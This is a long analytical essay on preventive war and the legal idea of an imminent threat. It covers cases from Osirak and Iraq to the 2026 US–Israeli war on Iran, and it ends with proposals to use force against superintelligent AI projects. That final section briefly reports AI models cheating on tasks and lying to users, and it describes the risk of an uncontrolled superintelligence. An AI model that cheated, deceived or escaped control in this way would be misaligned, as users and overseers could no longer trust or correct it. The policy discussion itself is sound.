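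McMahan's account of the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is too favourable to Israel. He writes that the raid caused no casualties, but it killed a French technician and, by most accounts, ten Iraqi soldiers. He also treats building the reactor as if it were planning an attack. Iraq was plainly hostile to Israel, but he concedes that Israel had no reason to expect a particular attack at a specific time.

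The third reply is hard to use because nobody can see an intention. McMahan writes that an infallible "intentionometer" would transform the ethics of preventive defence. Governments' intentions are harder to judge than individuals' because many officials with different aims share in their decisions. He suggests counting how many of the predictions about the behaviour of states in last year's newspapers came true.

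Even when leaders are guilty, a war mostly kills other people. The soldiers who would carry out a secret plan may never have heard of it, and some will have left the army before the planned attack. McMahan denies that soldiers are liable merely because they would obey an order to fight an unjust war, since nearly all soldiers would obey, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most civilians would also hurt someone if an authority told them to.

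McMahan finds it more plausible that volunteers share responsibility for what their government plans, because they chose to serve it. Conscripts share much less, so the case for attacking them has to be correspondingly stronger. But he adds that enlisting cannot make soldiers responsible for a threat that does not exist. So when a government attacks over a weapon that has only a 30 percent chance of existing, there is a 70 percent chance that none of the soldiers it kills are liable because of that weapon.

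McMahan suggests that someone who makes a credible but empty threat may bear most of the responsibility for the violence that follows. Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, so he was arguably partly responsible for others' mistake about them, though his conscripts were not.

A supporter of preventive war can answer that the people of a city destroyed by a nuclear bomb would be just as innocent. McMahan accepts that preventing a disaster can sometimes outweigh the wrong of killing innocent people, if everyone's losses are counted impartially. A rough way to account for that wrong in the worked example is to give each death the attack causes more weight than a death it fails to prevent. If each death it causes counts five times as much, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 12.5 percent. If each counts forty times as much, the threshold is 100 percent. McMahan does not propose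 a weight, and philosophers would disagree about one. He concludes that preventive war could be just in principle, but that governments will very rarely be able to justify one.

### Penalties for being wrong

If the greatest danger is a mistaken or dishonest claim, governments could make such claims expensive. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), propose a way to do this. Banta (2018), a critic of this approach, counts theirs among "the most sophisticated" proposals for preventive war. It would work in four stages:

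1. A government that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
2. If it receives authorisation and attacks, an impartial body later examines whether its claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate.
3. If the findings go against the government, it faces penalties. If they support it, the states that opposed the attack face penalties instead.
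4. If the Council blocks the proposal, the government may take it to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after an attack.

Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets in advance, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, so that a permanent member could not veto an unfavourable one. An occupying power that lost its case would also have much less control over the occupied country.

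The penalty could make a government's claims more believable. Suppose a government must deposit $100 billion and will lose it if investigators find no weapon. A government that is 90 percent sure the weapon exists expects to lose $10 billion, while one that is only 30 percent sure expects to lose $70 billion. Other states could therefore learn something about how sure a government is from its willingness to accept these terms.

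The scheme would work less well against governments that are sincerely overconfident in their evidence. Bush and Blair appear to have believed that Iraq had weapons, and a government that is sure of its evidence has little fear of a penalty for being wrong. The examination beforehand would then matter more, because the states signing the contract would have a reason to ask how many sources supported each claim. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological factories rested essentially on one source, Curveball.

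A hidden programme also makes it riskier to ask the Council for permission, because evidence that a government shows to the Council may reach the suspect, which can then move its equipment or silence a source. A closed session would not help much if one of the suspect's allies had a seat. Waiting for permission does little harm if the programme is years from producing a weapon, and the government can use the time to press for inspections. Waiting does the most harm when the last chance to act is only days away, which is also when a frightened government is least likely to wait.

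Judging the claim afterwards may be just as hard. The Iraq Survey Group could search for more than a year because the United States and its partners occupied the country. After an air strike, the attacked government still controls the site and may keep investigators out. Even a complete search can only show whether a weapon existed. Luban points out that once a preventive war begins, nobody can find out whether the attack it was meant to prevent would have come.

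Penalties for states that oppose an attack need particular care. If there is a 30 percent chance that a weapon exists, states that sensibly vote against bombing will still be wrong about the weapon three times in ten. Fining them for the outcome would push them to approve doubtful wars. Buchanan and Keohane partly deal with this by requiring investigators to consider whether a government's justification for attacking was reasonable, as well as whether its facts were right. The same standard would have to apply to states that opposed the attack.

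The United States would probably not accept such limits willingly, but it might benefit from them. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the war in Iraq.

The scheme does not answer McMahan's objection about liability. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, he agrees with most of Doyle's proposals for new laws and institutions to deal with distant threats, but says that they largely overlook an important moral constraint on preventive war. An impartial body can test whether a weapon exists and make the attacking government pay if it does not. The payment may help rebuild the country that was attacked, but it cannot compensate the soldiers who died defending it.

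## How has the idea of an imminent threat been used since Iraq?

No government has agreed to accept a penalty if its grounds for a preventive war turn out to be false. Since 2003, American presidents have continued to decide for themselves which threats are imminent. They have applied the word to terrorists with no known date for an attack, and to a nuclear programme that the United States had bombed eight months earlier. In their formal explanations to the UN Security Council, they have usually relied on grounds other than imminence.

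### Preemption after the missing weapons

By March 2006 the Bush administration knew that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and that month's *National Security Strategy* admitted that the pre-war estimates were wrong. On the same page, it said that the place of preemption in American strategy "remains the same". It repeated the 2002 wording about acting despite uncertainty over the time and place of an attack, on the grounds that an attack with WMD could be so "devastating". The 2002 strategy had argued that the concept of imminent threat needed adapting, but the 2006 passage on preemption did not mention imminence and presented the policy as an application of "long-standing principles of self defense".

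The 2006 National Security Strategy drew three lessons from Iraq. The first was that American intelligence had to improve, which nobody disputed. The second was that hidden programmes always leave some uncertainty, as when analysts underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. That was true, but before the 2003 war analysts made the opposite error and reported weapons that did not exist. If analysts can err badly in both directions, a government has reason to trust its estimates less, whether they are alarming or reassuring. The third lesson was that Saddam had played "a dangerous game" by bluffing, and that his refusal to clear up the ambiguity had "forced" the United States to act. This leaves out the inspectors, who had been clearing up some of the ambiguity in Iraq until just before the invasion.

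Stephen Hadley, by then the national security adviser, said that the preemption doctrine "remains sound", according to CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy*. In *Statement on the 2006 National Security Strategy*, Susan Rice (2006) complained that the administration had reaffirmed a "discredited doctrine" and moved its presumed target from Iraq to Iran. The White House still set no standard of proof and still left the judgement to the president. In practice, Bush was more cautious than his strategy suggested. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon seven months after the strategy's release, and he did not attack it or Iran.

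### A broader imminence for terrorists

The Obama administration did much more to develop the idea of imminence, mostly to explain why it could kill particular members of al-Qaeda. In September 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher who was an American citizen. Six weeks later, a draft Department of Justice white paper, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), set out when such a killing would be lawful. It covered only senior leaders who were planning operations to kill Americans, and it set three conditions. An "informed, high-level official" had to determine that the target posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the law of war.

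The lawyers then said that a threat could be imminent without "clear evidence that a specific attack" would happen in the immediate future. They reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders were continually plotting and would attack whenever they could. The government could not know about every plot, so it could never be confident that none was about to happen. A planner might also disappear as an attack approached, leaving little time to stop him. An official could therefore conclude that someone "personally and continually" involved in planning attacks was an imminent threat, whatever the state of any particular plot.

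This resembles the Strategy's sentence about time and place, but it suits al-Qaeda much better than it suited Iraq. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of Americans, so nobody doubted its intent, and Congress had authorised force against it. The official still needed evidence of the target's identity, rank and activities, which an intelligence agency can realistically find.

The Justice Department lawyers' argument is weaker where it relies on a lack of evidence. If a member of a terrorist group had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there was no evidence that he had "renounced or abandoned" them, the lawyers thought this would support a finding that he was still an imminent threat. But a man who quietly leaves such a group has good reason not to announce it. The lawyers also cited Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, who had told Parliament in 2004 that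 a state might act without specific evidence of where terrorists would strike or how. Goldsmith, however, was speaking of cases with "evidence of further imminent attacks", while the Justice Department did not require evidence that an attack was coming soon.

The white paper did not explain how much an official had to know to count as "informed". No one outside the executive branch would check this either, because the lawyers thought courts were not suited to review such "inherently predictive judgments". The ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, drew attention to both the loose definition of imminence and the lack of court review in *A 'profoundly disturbing' memo?*.

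In December 2016, shortly before leaving office, the Obama administration published a fuller account of its legal position, which covered force against states as well as terrorists. To decide whether an attack was imminent, officials were to consider:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
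- how much harm it would probably do;
- whether there would be later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Jay Bybee had used several of these factors in his 2002 advice on Iraq. Obama's lawyers did not repeat his claim that a relatively low probability of attack could be enough, and they required a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack was imminent. This standard is closer to Matthew Waxman's test of reasonable necessity than to the white paper's reliance on an informed official's judgment. But the lawyers did not say how much weight each factor should have, so two officials who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether an attack was imminent.

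They also included a rule that once a government had lawfully used force against an armed group, it did not have to show that another attack was imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities had not ended. The rule makes sense for a war in progress, since armies don't have to prove imminence before every battle. In 2026 it became central to the American case for war with Iran.

### The killing of Soleimani

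On 2 January 2020 an American air strike in Iraq killed Qassem Soleimani. He commanded the Qods Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that supports militias abroad. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said there was no doubt that Soleimani had been plotting a series of imminent attacks. Middle East Eye's *US didn't know when, where Soleimani attacks would take place* (2020) quotes him as adding, "We don't know precisely when, and we don't know precisely where".

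Pompeo's admission did not prove him wrong, because a government can have good evidence of a plot without knowing its date, but other officials made his claim look weaker. President Trump said he believed Iran would have attacked four embassies. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, said he had seen no intelligence about four embassies and that Trump was expressing a belief. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said it was "certainly consistent with the intelligence to assume" such attacks. That is a low standard, because many plots would have been consistent with what Soleimani had been doing for years. On 13 January Trump tweeted that the attack had been imminent, but that "it doesn't really matter because of his horrible past!" The United States Institute of Peace includes both remarks in a collection of official statements.

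Like the second half of Trump's tweet, the formal explanation relied more on the past than on an imminent threat. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), Ambassador Kelly Craft told the Security Council that the strike responded to "an escalating series of armed attacks". She cited Iran's shooting down of an American surveillance drone in June 2019, a militia rocket attack that killed an American contractor on 27 December, and an attack by militias on the US embassy in Baghdad four days later. She did not claim that another attack was imminent. The White House's *Notice on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, sent to Congress, acknowledged a threat of further attack but said explicitly that the earlier attacks "justified sufficiently" the use of self-defence.

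Citing past attacks instead of future ones made the evidence easier to check, because other governments could find out whether a rocket had hit a base but could not inspect secret intelligence about a plot. Yet *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations*, published in the online law journal Just Security, pointed out that if no further attack is imminent, there is nothing to defend against. The best answer is that the past attacks were also evidence about the future, since an enemy who has struck several times in a few months will probably strike again. Craft could have made that argument, but it would not have settled whether killing Soleimani was necessary to stop the next attack, or why the United States could do it in Iraq, which the letter did not accuse of any attack.

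The White House also cited Congress's 2002 resolution on Iraq as authority under American law. Congress had not limited the resolution to removing Iraq's WMD, so a president could use its phrase "continuing threat posed by Iraq" seventeen years later to justify killing an Iranian general.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders in June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating over the nuclear programme. The United States joined the attack by striking nuclear facilities in Operation Midnight Hammer, and a ceasefire followed within days.

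The evidence about Iran's capability was much better than it had been for Iraq's. International inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The evidence about intent was weaker. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that US intelligence agencies judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When asked about this in June, Trump said she was wrong. Gabbard then said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. This is compatible with her earlier statement, which was about what Iran was doing, not what it could do.

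According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Israel and the United States both seemed to be relying on the theory of a "last window of opportunity", though experts disagreed about whether the facts supported them. The case had some force because Iran, if it had decided to build a bomb, might have needed so little time that nobody could have stopped it. But the stricter version of the theory requires an enemy that is committed to attacking, and the American agencies had not found that Iran was committed even to building the weapon.

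In its 27 June letter to the Security Council, the US government instead relied on collective self-defence, the right to help another state defend itself. It said it was helping Israel, which was already fighting Iran. That argument depends on whether Israel was acting lawfully. Israel argued that it had been at war with Iran for some time and so did not need a new justification. Iran had fired barrages of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. Each barrage had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies, including a strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

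### What officials knew in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. The American operation was called Epic Fury. Officials in Washington gave several accounts of the threat:

- Nuclear weapons: the White House said on 1 March that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat".
- Long-range missiles: in his State of the Union address shortly before the war, Trump said that Iran was developing missiles that could "soon" reach the United States.
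- Retaliation: Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on 2 March that Israel was going to attack Iran anyway, and that Iran would have responded by attacking American forces.

The first account conflicted with what the government had said before. Trump had declared after the 2025 strikes that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Gabbard assessed in March 2026 that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild its capacity to enrich. Shortly before the war, Rubio had said that Iran was "not enriching right now", though he added that it was trying to reach the point where it could. Iran still had enriched uranium buried deep underground, so a danger remained, but it was less immediate than in June 2025. Because the strikes had gained the government time, it could less easily claim that its last chance to act was about to pass.

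The claim about long-range missiles was even weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Gabbard testified that Iran "could begin to develop" an intercontinental missile before 2035 if it chose to.

On 17 March Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses terrorist threats. *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* (Kim, 2026) quotes his statement that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Kent also blamed the war on pressure from Israel and "its powerful American lobby", which Trump denied. Citing Kent was awkward for the war's critics, because Democrats had opposed his appointment over his ties to far-right figures. He had seen intelligence that the public had not, but his resignation statement did not give the evidence for his conclusion.

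Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, disliked Kent's politics but agreed that there was "no credible evidence of an imminent threat". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, replied that he had received all the briefings and that the threat was clearly imminent. He said Iran was very close to a nuclear enrichment capability and was building missiles faster than anyone in the region could keep up with. His nuclear claim is hard to reconcile with Gabbard's assessment. His point about missiles is more plausible, and the government had made a similar argument to the Security Council a week earlier.

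### Who decides what is imminent?

Gabbard testified to the Senate the day after Kent resigned. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, read her own findings about enrichment back to her and asked whether Iran had posed an imminent threat. She declined to answer, saying that the intelligence community was not responsible for determining that and that the president was "the only person who can" (Watkins, *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible for saying if Iran was an imminent threat'*).

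Her answer is partly right. Calling a threat imminent has legal and political consequences, and it depends partly on how much risk a country is willing to bear, which analysts have no special authority to decide. But imminence also depends on facts. Analysts can estimate whether Iran had the means to attack, whether its leaders meant to, and how soon they could. In October 2002 the agencies stated how confident they were about several questions of this kind. If a president's conclusion settles the matter, no intelligence report can be used to show that he was mistaken.

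The 2011 white paper had already allowed one high-level official to decide that a threat was imminent, but the decision concerned a single terrorist and had to meet written criteria. Gabbard described one official making the same decision for a war against a country of about ninety million people, and she named no criteria.

If critics of the 2026 war are right, the decisions of 2003 and 2026 went wrong in different ways. Before the invasion of Iraq, the intelligence agencies reported weapons that did not exist. In 2026 they apparently told the president that Iran was not enriching uranium and had not begun to rebuild, and he went to war anyway. If so, better intelligence would not have helped, because the decision depended so little on it. But Kim reports that once the fighting began, outdated information probably led the United States to fire a missile that hit an elementary school and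 killed more than 165 people.

### An attack that one's ally provokes

Rubio's account was the only one that pointed to an attack in the near future. He predicted that if Israel struck, Iran would very likely retaliate against American bases. The prediction was sound, and Iran did strike targets across the region after the war began. Judged only by probability and timing, this was a much stronger case for imminence than anything the Bush administration had presented about Iraq.

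The US argument fails the requirement that self-defense be necessary. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, calls the argument "double preemption". He says that a state involved in the first attack cannot claim to be defending itself against the response, since it could stop taking part. Even a state that is not involved must use whatever influence it has to dissuade the attacker. The United States was Israel's closest ally and its partner in the operation. If its argument were valid, any two allies could create an imminent threat by agreeing that one of them would attack first.

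The government's preparations also cast doubt on this account. The State Department did not tell Americans to leave the region until four days after the strikes began, when airspace had already closed. Rubio later withdrew the suggestion that Israel's plans had determined the timing.

Another explanation for the timing is that American and Israeli intelligence had found a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Carnegie Endowment thinks it likely that this weighed heavily in the decision. Lawyers use "window of opportunity" to mean the last chance to prevent an attack, which is different from a good chance to carry one out.

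### The war that had not ended

The government did not rest its formal case on any of these accounts. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that the operation was "the latest stage" of an armed conflict already under way, and that the United States was defending itself and Israel. He wrote that any analysis of imminence had to take account of Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He also wrote that since June 2025 Iran had greatly expanded its production of ballistic missiles to shield an effort to rebuild its nuclear programme.

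This was the best argument for acting soon. If Iran had enough missiles to overwhelm the region's air defences, a later strike on its nuclear sites would have led to many more deaths, or nobody would have dared to order one. In the threshold formula, waiting would have increased the harm from using force. But the argument also depends on evidence that Iran was likely to build a nuclear weapon while its missiles deterred an attack, and then use it. As evidence, Waltz cited Iran's past conduct and its refusal to give up the programme.

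Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" and argued that the conflict had never stopped. Iran and its partners had attacked American forces well over a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had attacked Israel directly in 2024. He described the ceasefire of June 2025 as only a pause for negotiations. No one had signed a peace agreement, every side was planning for more fighting, and the talks had failed. Rubinstein concluded that, because the war was still going on, the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent, or even that resuming the war was necessary and proportionate. He added that it could have shown necessity and proportionality anyway.

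Rubinstein supported this with the Obama administration's rule for long conflicts, quoting a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan. Egan had been speaking about armed groups, and only about imminence. Rubinstein extended the rule to necessity and proportionality, and to a war between states.

The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who had helped draft earlier American letters of this kind. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* and *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the lawyer objects that Waltz and Rubinstein confuse the law on how armies must behave once they are fighting with the law on whether a state may go to war at all. The first applies very easily, since capturing a single soldier may be enough to trigger it. Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine before February 2022,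 but hardly anyone thinks this made its full-scale invasion lawful.

The critic also disputes Rubinstein's facts. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and the State Department had listed it in October among eight wars he had ended. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. Omani mediators had expected the talks to continue the week after the United States attacked. And if the conflict had lasted since June, Trump had long since passed the sixty-day limit that American law sets on fighting without Congress's approval. The Reuters report *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades* (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026) notes that Rubinstein's statement came out days before a 1 May deadline for that approval.

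Rubinstein is more convincing when he says that a ceasefire need not end a war. Armies use truces to rearm, and few observers in late 2025 could have ruled out more fighting. Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, took the argument seriously but found it hard to accept. They had treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important factor in assessing Israel's 2025 attack. By 2026, they wrote, the strikes had set Iran's programme back and the ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting, so Israel's new operation was harder to justify. They thought the strongest claim available, if any would suffice, combined ongoing attack, necessity and anticipatory self-defence. The Carnegie Endowment found no public evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent in either the ordinary or the last-window sense.

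Rubinstein also presented Iran's "accelerated nuclear development" as a fact that critics had ignored. He gave no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Gabbard's statement a month earlier that Iran had made no attempt to rebuild its enrichment capacity.

### Iran's own use of the argument

Both sides of an old conflict can argue that it excuses them from proving that an attack is imminent. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025. If that war had not ended by January 2026, Iran could have claimed a right to attack American bases that month without showing that the United States was about to strike again. Washington would answer that Iran was the original aggressor, but Iran says the same about the United States, and no court has decided between them.

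Iranian officials have since described some of their own operations as "preemptive". Steinberg and colleagues had warned in 2002 that other states might borrow the American argument in this way. Iran has better evidence of danger than most states that might use the argument, because its enemies attacked it twice in nine months, both times during negotiations. Those attacks make it harder for American diplomats to persuade other governments that Iran's fears are invented, but Iran would still have to show that a particular strike was necessary for it to be lawful.

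Iranian politicians have also debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and a government that was bombed while still a member could make a reasonable case for withdrawing. The critic in Just Security expects the war to encourage proliferation more widely, because Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly did not protect it, while an actual bomb might have. A government worried about being attacked would notice the example of North Korea, which left the treaty and tested nuclear weapons.

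Withdrawal would also reduce the evidence available, because Iran would no longer have a treaty obligation to admit inspectors and foreign governments would have to rely more on satellites, spies and inference. They would probably read the withdrawal as a sign that Iran was building a weapon. But it would be a weaker sign than before the 2025 strikes, because even without a weapons programme, Iran might now want to keep inspectors from learning where its remaining equipment was. The strikes may therefore have made it harder to tell whether Iran wants a bomb or only fears another attack.

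### Has the 2002 claim become law?

The Bush administration's claim has been most widely accepted when applied to terrorists. Several Western governments accept that a state may act against a group that has already attacked it, without knowing when or where the next attack will come. This is easier to defend than the rest of what the Strategy proposed.

The 2002 strategy's broad view of imminence has not become law for strikes against states, and even the United States has been reluctant to claim it as a legal right. It defended the invasion of Iraq by citing Security Council resolutions, the killing of Soleimani by citing past attacks, and the war of 2026 by citing a conflict that it claimed had never ended. The critic in Just Security goes further and writes that the US government has "never adopted" a theory of preventive self-defence. That is true of its formal statements to other countries,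 but Bybee's internal opinion of 2002 came very close to adopting one.

Other governments have not adopted it either. In 2026, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted their military cooperation to avoid taking part in what they considered an illegal war, and many European leaders refused to join.

US practice has nevertheless moved towards the Strategy. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel for bombing a reactor in Iraq. In 2025 it helped Israel bomb nuclear sites in Iran, although its own agencies had not concluded that Iran was building a weapon. Rubinstein's statement also contains reasoning similar to the Strategy's. In a footnote he argues that the "last effective opportunity" to stop a nuclear attack would come before a hostile state obtains the weapon. In the main text he says that any judgement of imminence should consider how destructive nuclear weapons are, and that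 secrecy makes the danger worse. He did not need these arguments for his conclusion, but a later administration could cite them.

American lawyers have mostly avoided relying on the 2002 claim. The Strategy at least required a government to argue that a future attack was likely or terrible enough to justify acting now. Under Rubinstein's main argument, a government has to show only that its enemy attacked in the past and that the conflict has not ended. Past attacks are easier to prove than future ones, but they don't show whether anyone was about to attack when the bombing began.

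## Who argues for striking first against dangerous AI projects, and on what evidence?

The Bush administration wanted to keep its enemies from getting weapons that already existed. Some writers on AI argue that governments may have to use force to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which nobody has built yet. ASI means AI far more capable than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. One group fears that ASI would kill everyone, no matter who built it or why, and wants a treaty that bans it, with force as a last resort. Another group expects governments to attack their rivals' AI projects because the first country to control an ASI might dominate all the others. This group wants to make such attacks rarer and more predictable.

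### The model treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made the best-known early call for force in *TIME* magazine in 2023. He proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development and wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an ASI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

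Developers train modern AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the models' internal values. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would have to report runs of more than 10²² in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Anyone who owned more computing power than sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it where the agency could inspect it.

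*Article XII* of the treaty covers what happens when someone breaks these rules. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that, because of the scale and speed of the threat, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Its main terms are:

- Trigger: a government needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is working towards ASI in breach of the rules or "imminently intends" to.
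- Last resort: except in emergencies, the government must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Limits: the action must be necessary and proportionate. The government may not use it to seize territory or change a regime, and must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- Public justification: at the outset, or as soon as security allows, the government must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
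- Review: an Executive Council of fifteen states decides afterwards whether the action met these terms. If it did not, the Council can call for sanctions, among other penalties.

The permitted actions range from sabotage and the seizure of chips to military force. One government can take them on its own judgement, because the Council reviews them afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. A country outside the treaty has made no such promise and would probably see an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

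The treaty does not define "credible evidence". The phrase could mean little more than some evidence for the claim, the lowest of the four standards that international courts have used. The evidence also concerns the forbidden activity, not an attack. "Imminently" refers to when someone will start that activity, so a government could act under the treaty years before an ASI existed.

### A presumption about purpose

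The treaty defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hardly any developer would admit to building one, and most would sincerely deny it. Under Article II, therefore, a project that exceeds the training limits without the agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose a government secretly trains a weather-forecasting model using three times the permitted number of calculations. A rival that wants to act against it must have credible evidence of how large the training run was and that it lacked permission. The rival does not have to show that anyone wanted an ASI, or that this model could have become one. The treaty gives the suspected government no way to rebut the presumption, although the government could have asked for an exemption beforehand.

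The presumption applies only to the training limits. Hiding chips or doing forbidden research can also lead to force under Article XII, but in those cases the rival still needs evidence that the work is aimed at ASI.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team kept the presumption in a fuller draft that November, with more of its reasoning. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many existing models were trained with more computation than their limit allows. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times the permitted number of calculations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The presumption would have applied to all of those training runs, none of which produced an artificial superintelligence.

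Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better methods also cut the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in three years could match one that uses 27 times as many calculations today. They therefore accept flagging many harmless projects to avoid missing a single dangerous one. A mistaken inspection by the agency does little harm, but a mistaken missile strike by a government does a great deal.

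### What MIRI's draft changed

The enforcement article in MIRI's draft is almost word for word the same as in the September treaty. The more important changes are in who applies it:

| | September treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Fifteen states, deciding mostly by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Needs a majority of the Council | Needs consensus |
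| Permission for medium-sized training runs | The agency's silence for thirty days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Review of an attack | The Council reports to a conference of all members | No duty to report to such a conference |

Under the draft, the Council could not condemn an American attack unless the United States agreed, or inspect a suspected Chinese site unless China agreed. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies. They expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well as on inspectors. This arrangement may be realistic, but it weakens later review of the two governments most able to use force.

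Both versions are meant to settle suspicions before anyone attacks. A suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council orders an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

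Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but in the notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues say they think an explicit threat will deter more effectively, especially against governments that wrongly believe a recklessly built ASI would benefit them. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, since governments that come to fear ASI may attack each other with or without a treaty, and the treaty would give them inspections and a dispute procedure to try before using force.

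The notes cite as precedents the cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments use force against suspected weapons programmes, but they are poor examples of acting on good evidence. Investigators later found no large stockpiles in Iraq, and in 2025 American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb.

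Scher and colleagues argue that AI is dangerous based on evidence about the technology. Engineers cannot read a model's goals or set them directly. Developers have failed to stop their models from cheating on tasks, lying to users or giving answers they were trained to refuse. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

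None of this shows what is happening inside a particular foreign data centre. To find out, governments would combine satellite images, records of chip sales and power use, spying, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A government could have good evidence that ASI is dangerous but very poor evidence that its rival is building it.

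### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that nobody could control an ASI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share that fear but put more weight on what a country might do with an ASI it did control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that when one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will respond with "preventive sabotage". They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

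Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in a reply to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone had superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use ASI peacefully.
3. The likeliest way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one, or produce an AI that nobody controls.
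4. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They would be able to, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security.

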